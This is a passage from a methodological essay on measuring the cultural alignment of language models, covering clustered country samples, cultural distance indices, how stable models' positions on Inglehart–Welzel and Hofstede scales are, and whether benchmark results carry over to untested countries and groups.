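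A simulation of 236 nations tested how often regressions find false relationships when countries resemble their neighbors or countries with shared ancestry. Each nation had two characteristics that had no effect on each other, so a standard regression should wrongly find a relationship about 5 percent of the time. It found one up to 77 percent of the time when both characteristics clustered strongly by location, and 36 percent when they clustered strongly by ancestry. Under strong clustering by location, comparing countries only within their own continent still produced false positives 35 percent of the time. Models that accounted for similarities between related countries did better, although location still caused some false positives.

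Claessens and colleagues also reanalyzed 12 published correlations. After they controlled for location and ancestry, six were compatible with no relationship. This is a good reason to distrust simple correlations between countries, but it doesn't refute the original studies, because the reanalysis mostly tested the simplest version of each claim.

AI researchers face the same problem when they correlate a model's behaviour with a cultural score. Of the 16 languages in Fukui's experiment on safety instructions, four are Germanic, four Romance and two Slavic. If the model behaves similarly in the Germanic languages because they share vocabulary and sources of text, its behaviour could correlate with their high individualism scores even if individualism has no effect on it.

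### How many independent countries are there in 77?

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information related cases carry. If n cases fall into equal clusters of m, and cases in the same cluster have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

This is the number of unrelated cases that would estimate the overall average equally well. All n cases count in full if r is 0, but only the number of clusters matters if r is 1, because every case in a cluster then repeats the others.

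Take CulShield's 77 countries and territories and suppose that they fall into eight equal clusters, so that m is 77/8, or about 9.6. Assume also that r is 0.5. Then:

77 / (1 + 8.6 × 0.5) ≈ 14.5

So the 77 would carry about as much information about the world average as 14 or 15 unrelated countries. The 0.5 is an assumption, and real clusters are not equal. Claessens and colleagues simulated clustering at strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their measure isn't the same as r, but these values suggest a plausible range for it, and using them as r gives effective sample sizes of about 28, 14.5 and 10.

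Adding more countries from the same clusters soon adds little. With eight clusters and r = 0.5, one country per cluster gives an effective sample of 8, and two per cluster give 10.7. However many countries the team adds from these clusters, the effective sample can't exceed 8/r, or 16. To exceed that, the team needs countries from outside the eight clusters.

The right r depends on what the benchmark measures. If a chatbot does badly in Jordan because it has seen little Arabic text, it will probably do badly in Iraq too, and r will be high. Its knowledge of local taboos might vary much more between neighbouring countries, which would make r lower.

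The formula applies only to claims about the world as a whole. Someone who wants to know whether the chatbot works in Jordan should look at the result from Jordan, which is just as informative when Iraq is also on the list.

### Anthropology's answer

Anthropologists tried to address Galton's problem when they chose their cases. Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, started from more than 1,250 described societies. They put neighbouring societies with very similar cultures into clusters, then grouped clusters that showed weaker signs of shared history into 200 "sampling provinces". They generally chose one society from each province. They left 14 provinces without a society of their own because each was too similar to another province, and after a few other changes the sample had 186 societies.

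They also tied each society to a particular place and date, usually the community where the main researcher had worked. For instance, the sample includes the Babylonians at the end of Hammurabi's reign rather than Mesopotamia in general. This avoids combining customs that never existed together. An AI benchmark could similarly record that its answers about India come from, say, young adults in Mumbai in 2026.

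The procedure reduced Galton's problem but didn't remove it. Murdock and White counted only 85 of the 186 societies as free or nearly free of shared origins with others in the sample. The other 101 belonged to language groups with more than one member in the sample.

They also usually chose the best-described society in each province, so a poorly documented people was unlikely to be selected. Their claim that about 200 cases nearly exhaust the range of cultures applied only to known and adequately described cultures. The total they used to measure coverage therefore had the same weakness as a list of surveyed countries, because it left out peoples who hadn't been adequately studied.

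Most of the 186 societies were preindustrial, so the list is of little use for testing a chatbot. Taking one case from each group of related cultures is a more useful idea, but you can't tell from a single case whether it represents its group, as the contrast between China and Japan in CulturalFrames showed. For a benchmark of modern countries, two or three per group is probably a better compromise.

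### Distance without axes

Another approach measures how far apart two populations' answers are, without using groups or axes. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) borrowed the fixation index from genetics, where it measures how separate two populations are. They treated each question in the World Values Survey as a gene and each answer as a variant of it.

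For one question, cultural distance is:

distance = (D total − D within) / D total

D is the probability that two randomly chosen people give different answers. "Within" means that both people are drawn from the same country, and "total" means that they are drawn from the two countries combined.

Suppose 80 percent of people in one country agree with a statement and 20 percent in another do. Two people from the same country differ with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the countries count equally, half of all the people agree, so the total is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. The distance is (0.50 − 0.32) / 0.50 = 0.36, which means that 36 percent of the variance in answers lies between the two countries. (The article also prints a variance formula that would give 0.72 here, and 2 for two countries in complete disagreement. A share can't be 2, so the version above is presumably the intended one.)

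Muthukrishna and colleagues average this over all the questions. The result depends on how people's answers are distributed, so it can distinguish a country where everyone is moderate from one split between two extremes, even if their averages are the same. It also doesn't require researchers to rotate axes or draw zones.

The data come from 170,247 people in 80 countries, home to about 85 percent of the world's population. The distance from the United States is 0.026 for Canada, 0.115 for Japan, 0.150 for China and 0.234 for Egypt, the furthest country. These distances are all well below the 0.36 in the example because answers to most survey questions vary more within countries than between them.

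Distance can correct some impressions the map gives. Russia (0.089) is closer to China than Japan is (0.118), even though Japan and China share a zone. On these questions at least, putting Orthodox and Confucian countries in the same quadrant is less strange than it seems.

Values vary much more between regions in India than in the United States. The average distance between Indian regions is 0.11, nearly as large as the distance between the United States and Japan, while the average between American regions is 0.01. A single sample therefore covers much more of the variation in values in the United States than in India.

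These distances allow an estimate of how much of the variation in values CulturalFrames covers. Its ten countries lie between 0.026 and 0.150 from the United States, a span that covers 53 percent of the full range of 0 to 0.234. Fourteen of the 79 other countries are further from the United States than any of the ten, and 11 of those 14 have Muslim majorities. Measured from China, the ten span 61 percent of the range. Both percentages are rough, partly because, as Muthukrishna and colleagues warn, a doubled index doesn't mean that two countries are twice as different.

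The choice of reference country matters for Hofstede's dimensions too. Individualism correlates at −0.51 with cultural distance from the United States but only −0.02 with cultural distance from China. A team that chooses countries that vary in individualism therefore covers differences that stand out to Americans, and may miss many that a Chinese researcher would notice first.

A team could also define coverage as the share of countries or people culturally close to somewhere it has tested. The limit for "close" is arbitrary. If it is a distance below 0.05, a test in the United States would cover five countries (itself, Australia, Britain, Canada and Singapore) with about 6 percent of the world's people. A test in China would cover only China, because even Vietnam is 0.057 away, but China has 17 percent of the world's people.

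### What distance inherits from the survey

Cultural distance doesn't use the axes, but it still depends on a questionnaire. If the survey doesn't ask about food, humour or how to address an elder, two countries can differ completely on these and still have a distance of zero. Every question also counts equally, so a topic with ten questions has ten times the influence of a topic with one. Researchers can calculate a separate distance for a single topic, such as family values, but only if the survey covers it.

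Muthukrishna and colleagues tested the index by randomly removing half of the questions. The new distances still correlated with the old ones at 0.95 for the United States and 0.87 for China. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few questions, but it could still change with kinds of questions that the survey left out.

They also merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important", because people in some countries avoid the ends of a scale. This makes answers easier to compare across countries, but it discards real differences in how strongly people hold a view. It also can't correct for a question that people in two countries understand differently.

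*Machine Learning Culture* uses a newer method, which measures the distance between two countries by how accurately a program can tell which one a respondent comes from. The program uses combinations of answers that a question-by-question average leaves out, but the answers come from the same survey, so the method has similar limits.

The data also go out of date. The original distances use surveys from 2005 to 2014. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* updated them with later surveys but kept the older data for countries without newer surveys, so two distances in the same list can be based on data from different decades.

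The index has no distances for countries without a survey. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* used the index to study international students on an American business course, and had to exclude 23 of them because it had no value for their home countries. An AI team could calculate the missing distances by asking people in those countries the same survey questions.

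## What does a model's position on a cultural scale tell us?

Researchers also use these frameworks to place AI models on cultural scales. They give a language model the questions from a human survey, score its answers much as they would a country's, and see which countries have similar scores. They do this to measure cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers match those of people from a given culture.

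The tests agree fairly well that models lean towards self-expression values, but they are much less reliable about which country a model is closest to. Changing the prompt's tone can move a model a long way on the Inglehart–Welzel map. In tests that use Hofstede's questionnaire, the nearest country can depend on a number the researcher picks.

### Putting a model on the map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this kind of test. The final version, published in 2024, covers five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all now old.

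The researchers told each model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey, asked the ten questions behind the map, and accepted only a number or a listed option as a reply. For every model except GPT-3, they repeated this with nine other descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results.

Tao and colleagues calculated the model's position from its answers by treating it as one more respondent. They standardized the answers with the human averages and standard deviations, then applied the weights from the human data, so the model's answers don't affect the axes.

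GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 4.10 from Jordan, the furthest of the 107 countries and territories. GPT-4 was closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand, and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden. All five models scored towards the self-expression end of its axis, but they varied more on the other axis.

GPT-4o could be only 0.20 from Finland on the map and still give quite different answers to several of the ten questions, because the map's two components captured only 39 percent of the variation in answers. Tao and colleagues calculated them from individual people's answers. For country averages, De Benedictis and colleagues found a figure of 71 percent.

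Their second experiment is another reason for caution. The prompts described the model as someone born and living in a named country. This helped in 71 percent of cases, and GPT-4o's average distance from the countries' real positions fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default closeness to Finland therefore probably had little to do with an ability to reproduce Finnish views.

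### How steady is the position?

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad repeated the test with twelve models. Nine were small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including four from China and AceGPT, which was trained for Arabic speakers. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nguyen and Ahmad also placed 88 countries on the map for comparison.

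Each model answered the ten questions under 30 wordings of the instruction, made up of ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). Nguyen and Ahmad also kept the wording fixed and asked each question ten times with different random seeds, which change the random choices a model makes as it writes. They combined the results into a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

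NSR = (σ seed + σ prompt) / σ culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much the model's answers vary across seeds, the second how much they vary across wordings, and the third how much average answers vary across models. If they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. Nguyen and Ahmad treat a ratio above 1 as too noisy to interpret.

Of the 120 pairs of models and questions (twelve models, ten questions), three had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the other 117 pairs (42 percent) and above 2 in 14. The highest, 5.56, was for AceGPT on abortion. Bigger models weren't always steadier. The ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on none for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

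Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, the largest shift in the study, but it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. On average, the friendly and combative tones both moved models towards secular and self-expression values.

Two models got no position because they always refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT refused the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that safety training makes models likely to refuse the same questions that best separate countries. They had tried to get around another refusal by rewording the question about God. When they restored the survey's wording, the median ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95, so the rewording had made the answers less reliable.

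All ten models that got a position on the map, including the four Chinese ones, landed in its self-expression half. Nguyen and Ahmad take this as a replication of the Western lean, which seems fair, but the criterion is loose. Even an exactly average country falls in that half, because the map's zero point is below the average. Calling all the models Western also groups very different positions together. GPT-4o-mini was on the traditional side at (6.05, −1.72), about 7 units from Qwen2.5-3B, which was very secular at (1.81, 3.96).

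### Noise compared with what?

The denominator of Nguyen and Ahmad's fraction, which they call the cultural signal, measures how much the models differ from one another and does not take countries into account.

The ratio of variation within each model's answers to variation between models gets worse when models agree. Suppose all twelve models rate the importance of God between 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each model's own answers vary by 0.5. The ratio is 1.7, a clear failure. But country averages run from 3.48 in China to 9.87 in Yemen, so all twelve models are clearly far from Yemen's average. Models that gave very different answers for reasons unrelated to culture would have a better ratio.

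How much a model's sensitivity to wording matters depends on which countries are being compared. On homosexuality, 25 of 29 alternative wordings changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale. That is a lot for a single question, but the gap between Armenia and Sweden is 7.34 points, about six times as large. Changes in wording could therefore easily move Claude past a few countries, but they would rarely move it from Sweden's position to Armenia's.

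The ratio is also a fairly easy test to fail. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise, although independent errors partly cancel. If each is 0.6, the sum is 1.2, but the usual formula (the square root of the summed squares) gives 0.85. For the two OpenAI models, the variation across wordings includes some random sampling variation, so the sum counts part of that variation twice. Averaging over ten wordings, as Tao and colleagues did, also leaves less noise than the ratio includes.

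The 42 percent is therefore good evidence against using one round of questions to rank models by how Western they are, but weak evidence about whether a model is closer to Finland or to Jordan. Nguyen and Ahmad could test that with their existing data by dividing the noise by the standard deviation of the 88 country averages instead.

The shift of 2.4 units is more relevant, because the map shows models and countries together. But Nguyen and Ahmad calculated their axes from country averages, which spreads countries further apart than on Tao and colleagues' map, so each unit is a smaller share of the spread between countries. If the countries' component scores have a standard deviation of 1, the conversion formula increases it to 1.81 on the horizontal axis, and 2.4 units is about 1.3 standard deviations. A shift of that size would still give a model completely different neighbours, though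 only one of the ten models moved that far.

### Newer models and fuller answers

Recent studies have moved away from ten averages. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages. It covered 13 country-language pairs, such as Arabic in Egypt and English in Kenya, and compared the models' replies with the whole distribution of human answers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) also compared distributions. Comparing distributions is an improvement because a model can match a divided country's average without agreeing with anyone there.

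*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked models to state the distribution of answers in a given country at the time of a given survey. It scored people and models by the same rule, weighting the questions on each axis equally. Models did better at placing countries than at tracking how they changed. This tests what a model knows about countries, not how it answers when no country is mentioned.

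The Western lean may also come from a few topics. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn put 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey to ten models in 11 languages. The models, regardless of developer, gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance. Naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to those of its people than prompting in its language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. A map based on ten questions, including ones about homosexuality and abortion, could make such a model look more thoroughly Western than it is.

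### Hofstede tests and the free constant

*Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a "Cultural Alignment Test" that uses the VSM 2013. The researchers had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer as Americans, Chinese people and Arabs. They didn't have the free constants behind Hofstede's published scores, so they compared only the order of the three places on each dimension, using a correlation that is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse. The average correlation was 0.11 for GPT-4, −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and −0.73 for Llama 2. Random orders would average 0, so even GPT-4 did little better than chance, though three places are too few for a precise result.

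In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave the questionnaire to six models and added up each model's distance from a country across the six dimensions. They counted a total of 90 or less as strong alignment and a total above 90 and up to 120 as soft alignment. When asked in English, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was 68.5 points from the United States and 298.5 from China.

Those totals depend on the constants. Luther and Brown chose theirs so that the scores of all their models, taken together, centred on 50. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* sets all six constants to zero. With those constants and the same answers, DeepSeek-V3 would be 271.5 points from the United States. A researcher who fitted the constants to China's published scores could report a perfect match with China.

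The centring rule also makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the study. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) applied the rule to eight models and six countries, and its constant for long-term orientation was 31.5 instead of 44. The scores for identical answers would therefore differ by 12.5 points between the two papers.

In that second study, GPT-4's default answers were closest to Iran and furthest from the United States. The table shows the same comparison with other constants. The last two columns are recalculated from the published model scores and Hofstede's older country scores. The "fitted" column uses the constants that make GPT-4's scores match the American scores exactly when it answers as an average American.

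| Distance of GPT-4 from | Luther and Brown's constants | All constants zero | Constants fitted to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 89 | 265 | 126 |
| India | 95 | 237 | 72 |
| France | 100 | 318 | 118 |
| Japan | 111 | 356 | 175 |
| China | 121 | 283 | 157 |
| United States | 195 | 321 | 91 |

GPT-4's answers are the same in all three columns, but its nearest country is Iran in the first and India in the other two. The United States moves from last place to second.

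The constants cancel if you compare a model only with itself. GPT-4's default answers were 91 points from those it gave as an American, and 111 to 156 points from those it gave as someone from each of the other five countries, so GPT-4 does seem to lean American. In the first study, DeepSeek-V3's default was 65 points from its American answers and 170 from its Chinese ones, so the finding about DeepSeek also holds. But this method compares a model with its own idea of an American, which may be a stereotype.

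*Calibrated to Whom?* applied this approach to JEV, a model from September 2026 that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. In English, JEV's default profile was 61.5 points from its American profile and 111 from its Saudi one. Changing the persona from American to Saudi moved the answers by 87 percent of the published difference between the two countries, compared with 62 percent in Arabic.

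That sounds better than it is, because the answers also moved in other directions. It is like setting out for a place 100 metres north and ending up 87 metres north and 61 metres east, still 62 metres from the destination. Most of the error came from long-term orientation, on which the Saudi personas scored lower than the American ones, although the published Saudi score is higher. The overall direction was at least consistent across all eight ways of formatting the request.

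### Do the questionnaires' flaws carry over?

Some of the flaws in cultural scales clearly carry over to models. The power distance score means little even for countries, and it means no more when a model supplies the answers. A model could answer with perfect consistency, and we could still learn nothing about its attitude to hierarchy.

Models also have trouble with questions about a life they don't have. The uncertainty avoidance scale includes a question on how often respondents feel nervous and another on their health. Luther and Brown got models to answer by asking about "the average person", so the models were guessing about others instead of reporting on themselves. If a model calls the average person's health "fair" instead of "good", its uncertainty avoidance score rises by 40 points, the same as the gap between the United States (46) and France (86) in Hofstede's older tables.

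On ten of the 24 questions, the average answers differed by less than about one point across all 56 combinations of model and persona. Most of the differences on each dimension therefore came from one or two questions, so a model's "cultural profile" may reflect its answers about national pride and company rules more than any broader pattern.

One advantage of testing models is that researchers can easily match personas in everything but nationality, which is hard to do with human respondents. Luther and Brown ran each questionnaire 50 times because Hofstede recommends 50 respondents, and they used the most random setting to imitate the variety among people. But this is closer to interviewing one erratic person 50 times than surveying 50 people. Repetition makes the average more precise but doesn't remove any bias from the wording.

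A model's position on the map can also be exaggerated because a country's average includes people who disagree, so a single model can easily give a more extreme answer than any country's average. Four of the models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, including GPT-4o-mini, always rated the acceptability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while Sweden averages 8.47. Such answers may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini is so far out on the self-expression axis.

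A more basic doubt is whether the scales apply to models at all. *Faithful or evasive?* cites a warning that using human scales on AI without testing for measurement invariance risks an "ontological error", or treating a model as a kind of thing it isn't. For example, a model might combine answers that no country combines, such as rating God as very important and calling homosexuality always justifiable. The formula would still place it on the map, perhaps next to a country whose people hold moderate views on both.

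### Would another framework give different neighbours?

Two studies placed GPT-4 on different cultural scales, but their results are hard to compare because the studies also differ in almost everything else. Tao and colleagues found that its nearest countries on the map were Australia, Iceland and New Zealand, while Luther and Brown found that the nearest on Hofstede's dimensions was Iran. Luther and Brown tested only six countries, none of them among the three nearest on the map. They also used the most random setting, while Tao and colleagues used the least random one. In addition, the result for Iran depends on the constants.

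Nobody seems to have made a direct comparison. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn come closest. They put questions from both surveys to the same models, but they did so to study the effects of language and of naming a country. A proper comparison would require giving one model both questionnaires under the same prompts, using only countries with scores in both frameworks, and ranking those countries by their distance from the model in each. Researchers would still need to agree on how to handle Hofstede's constants.

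The two rankings would probably differ. The map is based on questions about religion, sexuality and trust, while the VSM's questions are mainly about work. A model could easily give typically Nordic answers to the first set and unusual answers to the second. Countries' relative positions also vary between the frameworks, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either test was wrong. It would mean that "culturally close to Finland" makes sense only relative to a particular framework.

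### Are surveys the wrong target?

In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, António Branco and colleagues reject survey statistics as a measure of cultural competence. They argue, in part, that surveys group people by things like class and education, while what people regard as their culture is usually shared across those groups. In Portugal, for example, people love fado, a traditional style of song, whatever their level of education, and a survey about trust and divorce doesn't measure that.

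Their alternative is a set of 327 questions in Portuguese that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer. The questions don't name the country, because people talking to a chatbot rarely do. One is about the year of the republican revolution, for example. Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama with extra training for European Portuguese, got 40 percent right, compared with 26 percent for the original Llama. But when the researchers told the models to assume a Portuguese context, Llama scored slightly higher, with 63 percent to Gervásio's 61. Gervásio's advantage therefore came mainly from assuming a Portuguese context without being told to.

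Branco and colleagues are right that surveys miss a lot, but their own test doesn't cover values. A model could know Portugal's fado singers and still give a couple in Lisbon marriage advice that suits people in Texas. Survey answers are a poor target for testing knowledge, but they are a reasonable one for testing values if the country is clear and the score allows for disagreement within it.

The best defence of survey tests is that no other source provides answers to the same questions from representative samples in so many countries. The tests can catch large errors with little effort. If a model still answers like a Finn after being told that it is Jordanian, its developer has learned something useful, and disputes over map units don't change that. The main finding has also held up across many models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports the same preference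 for self-expression over survival values.

Some evidence also suggests that survey differences correspond to something inside the models. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how far apart countries are in models' internal states and compared this with their distances in the World Values Survey. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, depending on the model and the part of it examined. Physical distance between countries had a correlation of only 0.25 with survey distance. The link also held among pairs that were equally far apart physically and in the same part of the world. These moderate correlations suggest that the survey has some relevance to how models represent countries.

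The defence is weakest on behaviour. People's answers to value surveys correlate with what they do, but Tao and colleagues warn that this may not be true of models. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) raises a related objection to closed answer options, which is that users rarely ask a chatbot to pick a number from 1 to 10.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models situations to respond to, built around the map's ten questions. These situations are much closer to real use than a questionnaire is. The paper then rescales the probability that a model chooses a given response to fit the survey's scale. On a ten-point question, a probability of 0.7 becomes 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, and the model gets a place on the map as before. This conversion is harder to defend than the use of situations, because a 70 percent chance of responding in a certain way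 isn't obviously equivalent to an average answer of 7.3 among people.

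## When does a result generalize to cultures that were not tested?

Suppose the wedding assistant gave good advice to 100 people in South Korea, and the company wants to advertise that the assistant "generalizes across cultures". The phrase could mean at least five things, and each depends on a different assumption.

| The result also holds for | Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Untested countries in the same group, such as Japan | The assistant does about equally well across the group | Very different results in two countries of the group |
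| Other people in South Korea | The 100 people resemble the rest, or differ only in ways the company can correct for | Worse results for similar people outside the sample |
| Other topics, such as funerals | Doing well on one topic goes with doing well on others | Good results for weddings and bad ones for funerals |
| Another framework's measure of culture | Both frameworks pick up the same differences | An improvement on one framework's questions and none on the other's |
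| Real use | Test scores rise and fall with the quality of the advice | Couples who find a high-scoring model's advice useless |

The evidence for all five is thin. In the best studies, models trained on survey answers apply some of what they learned to new countries and questionnaires, but most of the gain seems to have little to do with the particular country.

### Countries left out of the test

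*Transporting* explains that epidemiologists generalize a result when they apply it to the wider population they drew their sample from, and transport it when they apply it to a separate population. A company that tests countries picked at random from a list and then applies the result to the whole list is generalizing. AI teams seldom pick countries at random, so most of their claims about untested countries involve transporting a result.

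Repeating a test many times in similar places does little to show that its result holds in untested cultures. In social discounting tasks, people choose between keeping money and giving it to someone else, and they usually give up more for people they feel close to. More than 50 studies had found this pattern when Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, looked at who had taken part. Of 43 participant groups in comparable studies, 40 were American, university students or both.

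Tiokhin and colleagues then gave an adapted version of the task to 40 American students, 200 people in rural Bangladesh and 44 in rural Indonesia. After controlling for each recipient's need and whether the two people were related, they found that closeness clearly mattered to the Americans but had no detectable effect in the other two places. Some doubt remains because most of the villagers who gave anything away made inconsistent choices, so the task may have confused them. However, inconsistent participants behaved much like consistent ones.

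An AI team can directly test whether a result generalizes to other cultures by holding some countries out of training. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models to predict what share of a country's people choose each answer to a World Values Survey question. The training data covered 150 questions and 46 countries. They held out eight African countries and 11 middle-income countries, with Nigeria and Morocco in both groups, as well as a block of questions mostly about politics.

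Leaving the African countries out of training hurt predictions for them surprisingly little. On the new questions, all seven models' predictions fit the African countries as well as or better than the training countries by one measure. By a second measure, which accounts for how far apart the answer options are, all seven models' predictions fit the African countries slightly worse.

A control test makes this less impressive. Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each prompt with a randomly chosen one. For the African countries and familiar questions, the match between Llama 3 8B Instruct's predictions and people's answers rose from 0.650 before training to 0.881 after it, where 1 is perfect. With a random country in the prompt it was still 0.826. The share of the improvement that survived was:

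(0.826 − 0.650) / (0.881 − 0.650) = 0.76

Across the seven models, 57 to 88 percent of the improvement did not depend on the country. The models had mostly learned how people anywhere tend to divide on survey questions. That could be useful to a pollster, but it is weak evidence that a model has come to understand Ethiopia by learning about 46 other countries.

The African countries were left out of the extra training, but Africa is not a zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Jordan and Iraq stayed in the training set, and they probably improved the models' results for Egypt and Libya. The original models may also have been trained on the African countries' survey results, since these are public.

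A stricter test would leave out one whole zone at a time. A team whose benchmark includes countries from every zone could run this test on its existing results. Suppose a model scores between 76 and 84 in seven zones, with an average of 80, and 61 in the eighth. A team that had tested only those seven would have predicted about 80 for the eighth, which is 19 points too high. Repeating this for each zone would show how large such errors usually are, which is the best available guide to how wrong the team might be about a country that isn't in the benchmark.

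### Other people in a tested country

A model can fit a country's average and still misjudge groups within that country. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with survey answers in 14 countries, using descriptions that ranged from "a German man" to a rural, college-educated, married German man. Every method tested fitted the most narrowly defined groups less well than the broadest.

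The drop was small, though. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.25 out of 100 when the description had one characteristic and 80.99 when it had three. Some of the drop may come from the surveys, since narrow groups have few respondents and their recorded answers are less exact. The test used only gender, education, marital status and whether someone lives in a rural area. It left out religion and ethnicity, so it can't show whether a model that suits Indians on average also suits Tamil Christians.

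Researchers can sometimes correct for differences between the people they tested and the people a claim is about. In 2022, Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath proposed a way to work out when this is possible. *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* (Wen, Amir and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach. Researchers start by stating exactly what they want to know. For example, they might name the average score on one reasoning test among all school-going children in rural Thailand and Laos, rather than "intelligence". They then draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and add a mark, called a selection node, at each point where the populations differ, such as the age at which children start school.

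For the wedding assistant, the quantity might be the share of people planning a wedding who get advice they can use. Suppose the company finds that 90 percent of graduates and 60 percent of other people succeed, perhaps because graduates write more detailed requests. In the diagram, an arrow runs from education to success, and education gets a selection node because the share of graduates differs between countries.

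If 80 percent of the people tested were graduates, the overall success rate is:

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84

In a country where only 20 percent are graduates, the company should expect:

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.66

The assistant is no worse at helping either group. The overall rate falls by 18 points only because the mix of people has changed.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain. Only 20 of the 100 people tested were non-graduates, so their rate of 60 percent has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 points. The new estimate gives those 20 people four-fifths of the weight and has a standard error of about 9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 49 to 83 percent. If the company had tested only graduates, it would have no estimate for non-graduates, who make up most of the second country.

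The calculation assumes that in both countries graduates succeed 90 percent of the time and other people 60 percent. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* gives rules for telling from the diagram whether such a calculation is valid. If there are no selection nodes, the result carries over unchanged. If the populations differ only in ways that affect success through education, and the researchers know the education levels in both places, they can reweight the result by education. If country affects success in some other way, reweighting by education isn't enough.

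Language could easily be such a difference. If people in the second country write in a language the model handles badly, the success rates there might be 70 percent for graduates and 40 percent for non-graduates, and overall success would be 46 percent instead of 66. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* points out that researchers can't confirm the key assumption from the data they already have. They can check it with a little new data. If the assistant helps 60 percent of non-graduates everywhere, it should help about 18 of 30 in the new country. Nine or fewer successes would then occur in only about one in a thousand samples of that size.

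### Other topics

A difference between two countries on one task can reverse on a similar task. In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Wen and colleagues describe a study in which Japanese children waited longer than American children for a marshmallow, but American children waited longer when the reward was a wrapped gift. The likely reason is that Japanese families teach children to wait before eating, while American families teach them to wait before opening presents. Testing only marshmallows would have suggested that Japanese children are more patient in general.

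Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether some of Hofstede's dimensions reveal how countries group on the others. They used K-means clustering, a standard method, to sort the 65 countries with scores on all six dimensions into groups with similar scores. They then repeated the sorting with each of the 62 smaller sets of dimensions, from single dimensions to sets of five, and compared each result with the grouping based on all six.

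They compared groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which looks at pairs of countries. If two groupings put the same pairs together, the index is 1, and if they agree no more than random groupings would, it is about 0:

index = (shared pairs − pairs expected by chance) / (maximum − pairs expected by chance)

If eight countries are split into two groups of four and one country then switches groups, the new groups have five and three. The first grouping puts 12 pairs of countries together and the second puts 13 together, with nine pairs in common. With 28 possible pairs, chance alone would give 12 × 13 / 28, or about 5.6 shared pairs. The index uses the average of 12 and 13, or 12.5, as the maximum, so its value is (9 − 5.6) / (12.5 − 5.6), or about 0.49. Moving one country out of eight roughly halves the index from 1, so this is a demanding measure.

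The groupings were close to chance with only a few of the six dimensions, but the index rose above 0.8 with most of them. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the countries' scores with scores from language models that answered Hofstede's questionnaire as people from each country.

The high figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each smaller set is part of the full set it is compared with. If the six dimensions were completely unrelated and varied equally, the distances between countries on five of them would still correlate at √(5/6), or 0.91, with the distances on all six. Agreement would therefore rise as sets grew larger even if no dimension predicted another. The low figures are more convincing, since small sets matched the full set poorly even though the overlap raised their agreement. A cleaner test would split the six dimensions into two sets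 of three, which can be done in ten ways, and compare how each set groups the countries.

Hofstede meant his dimensions to describe different things, so it isn't surprising that one is a poor guide to the rest. That is still a good reason not to test a model on individualism alone and call it "aligned with Japan". The figures for language models are harder to interpret because each of the five models answered for only 13 countries. Some countries may have been grouped together because the same model answered for them.

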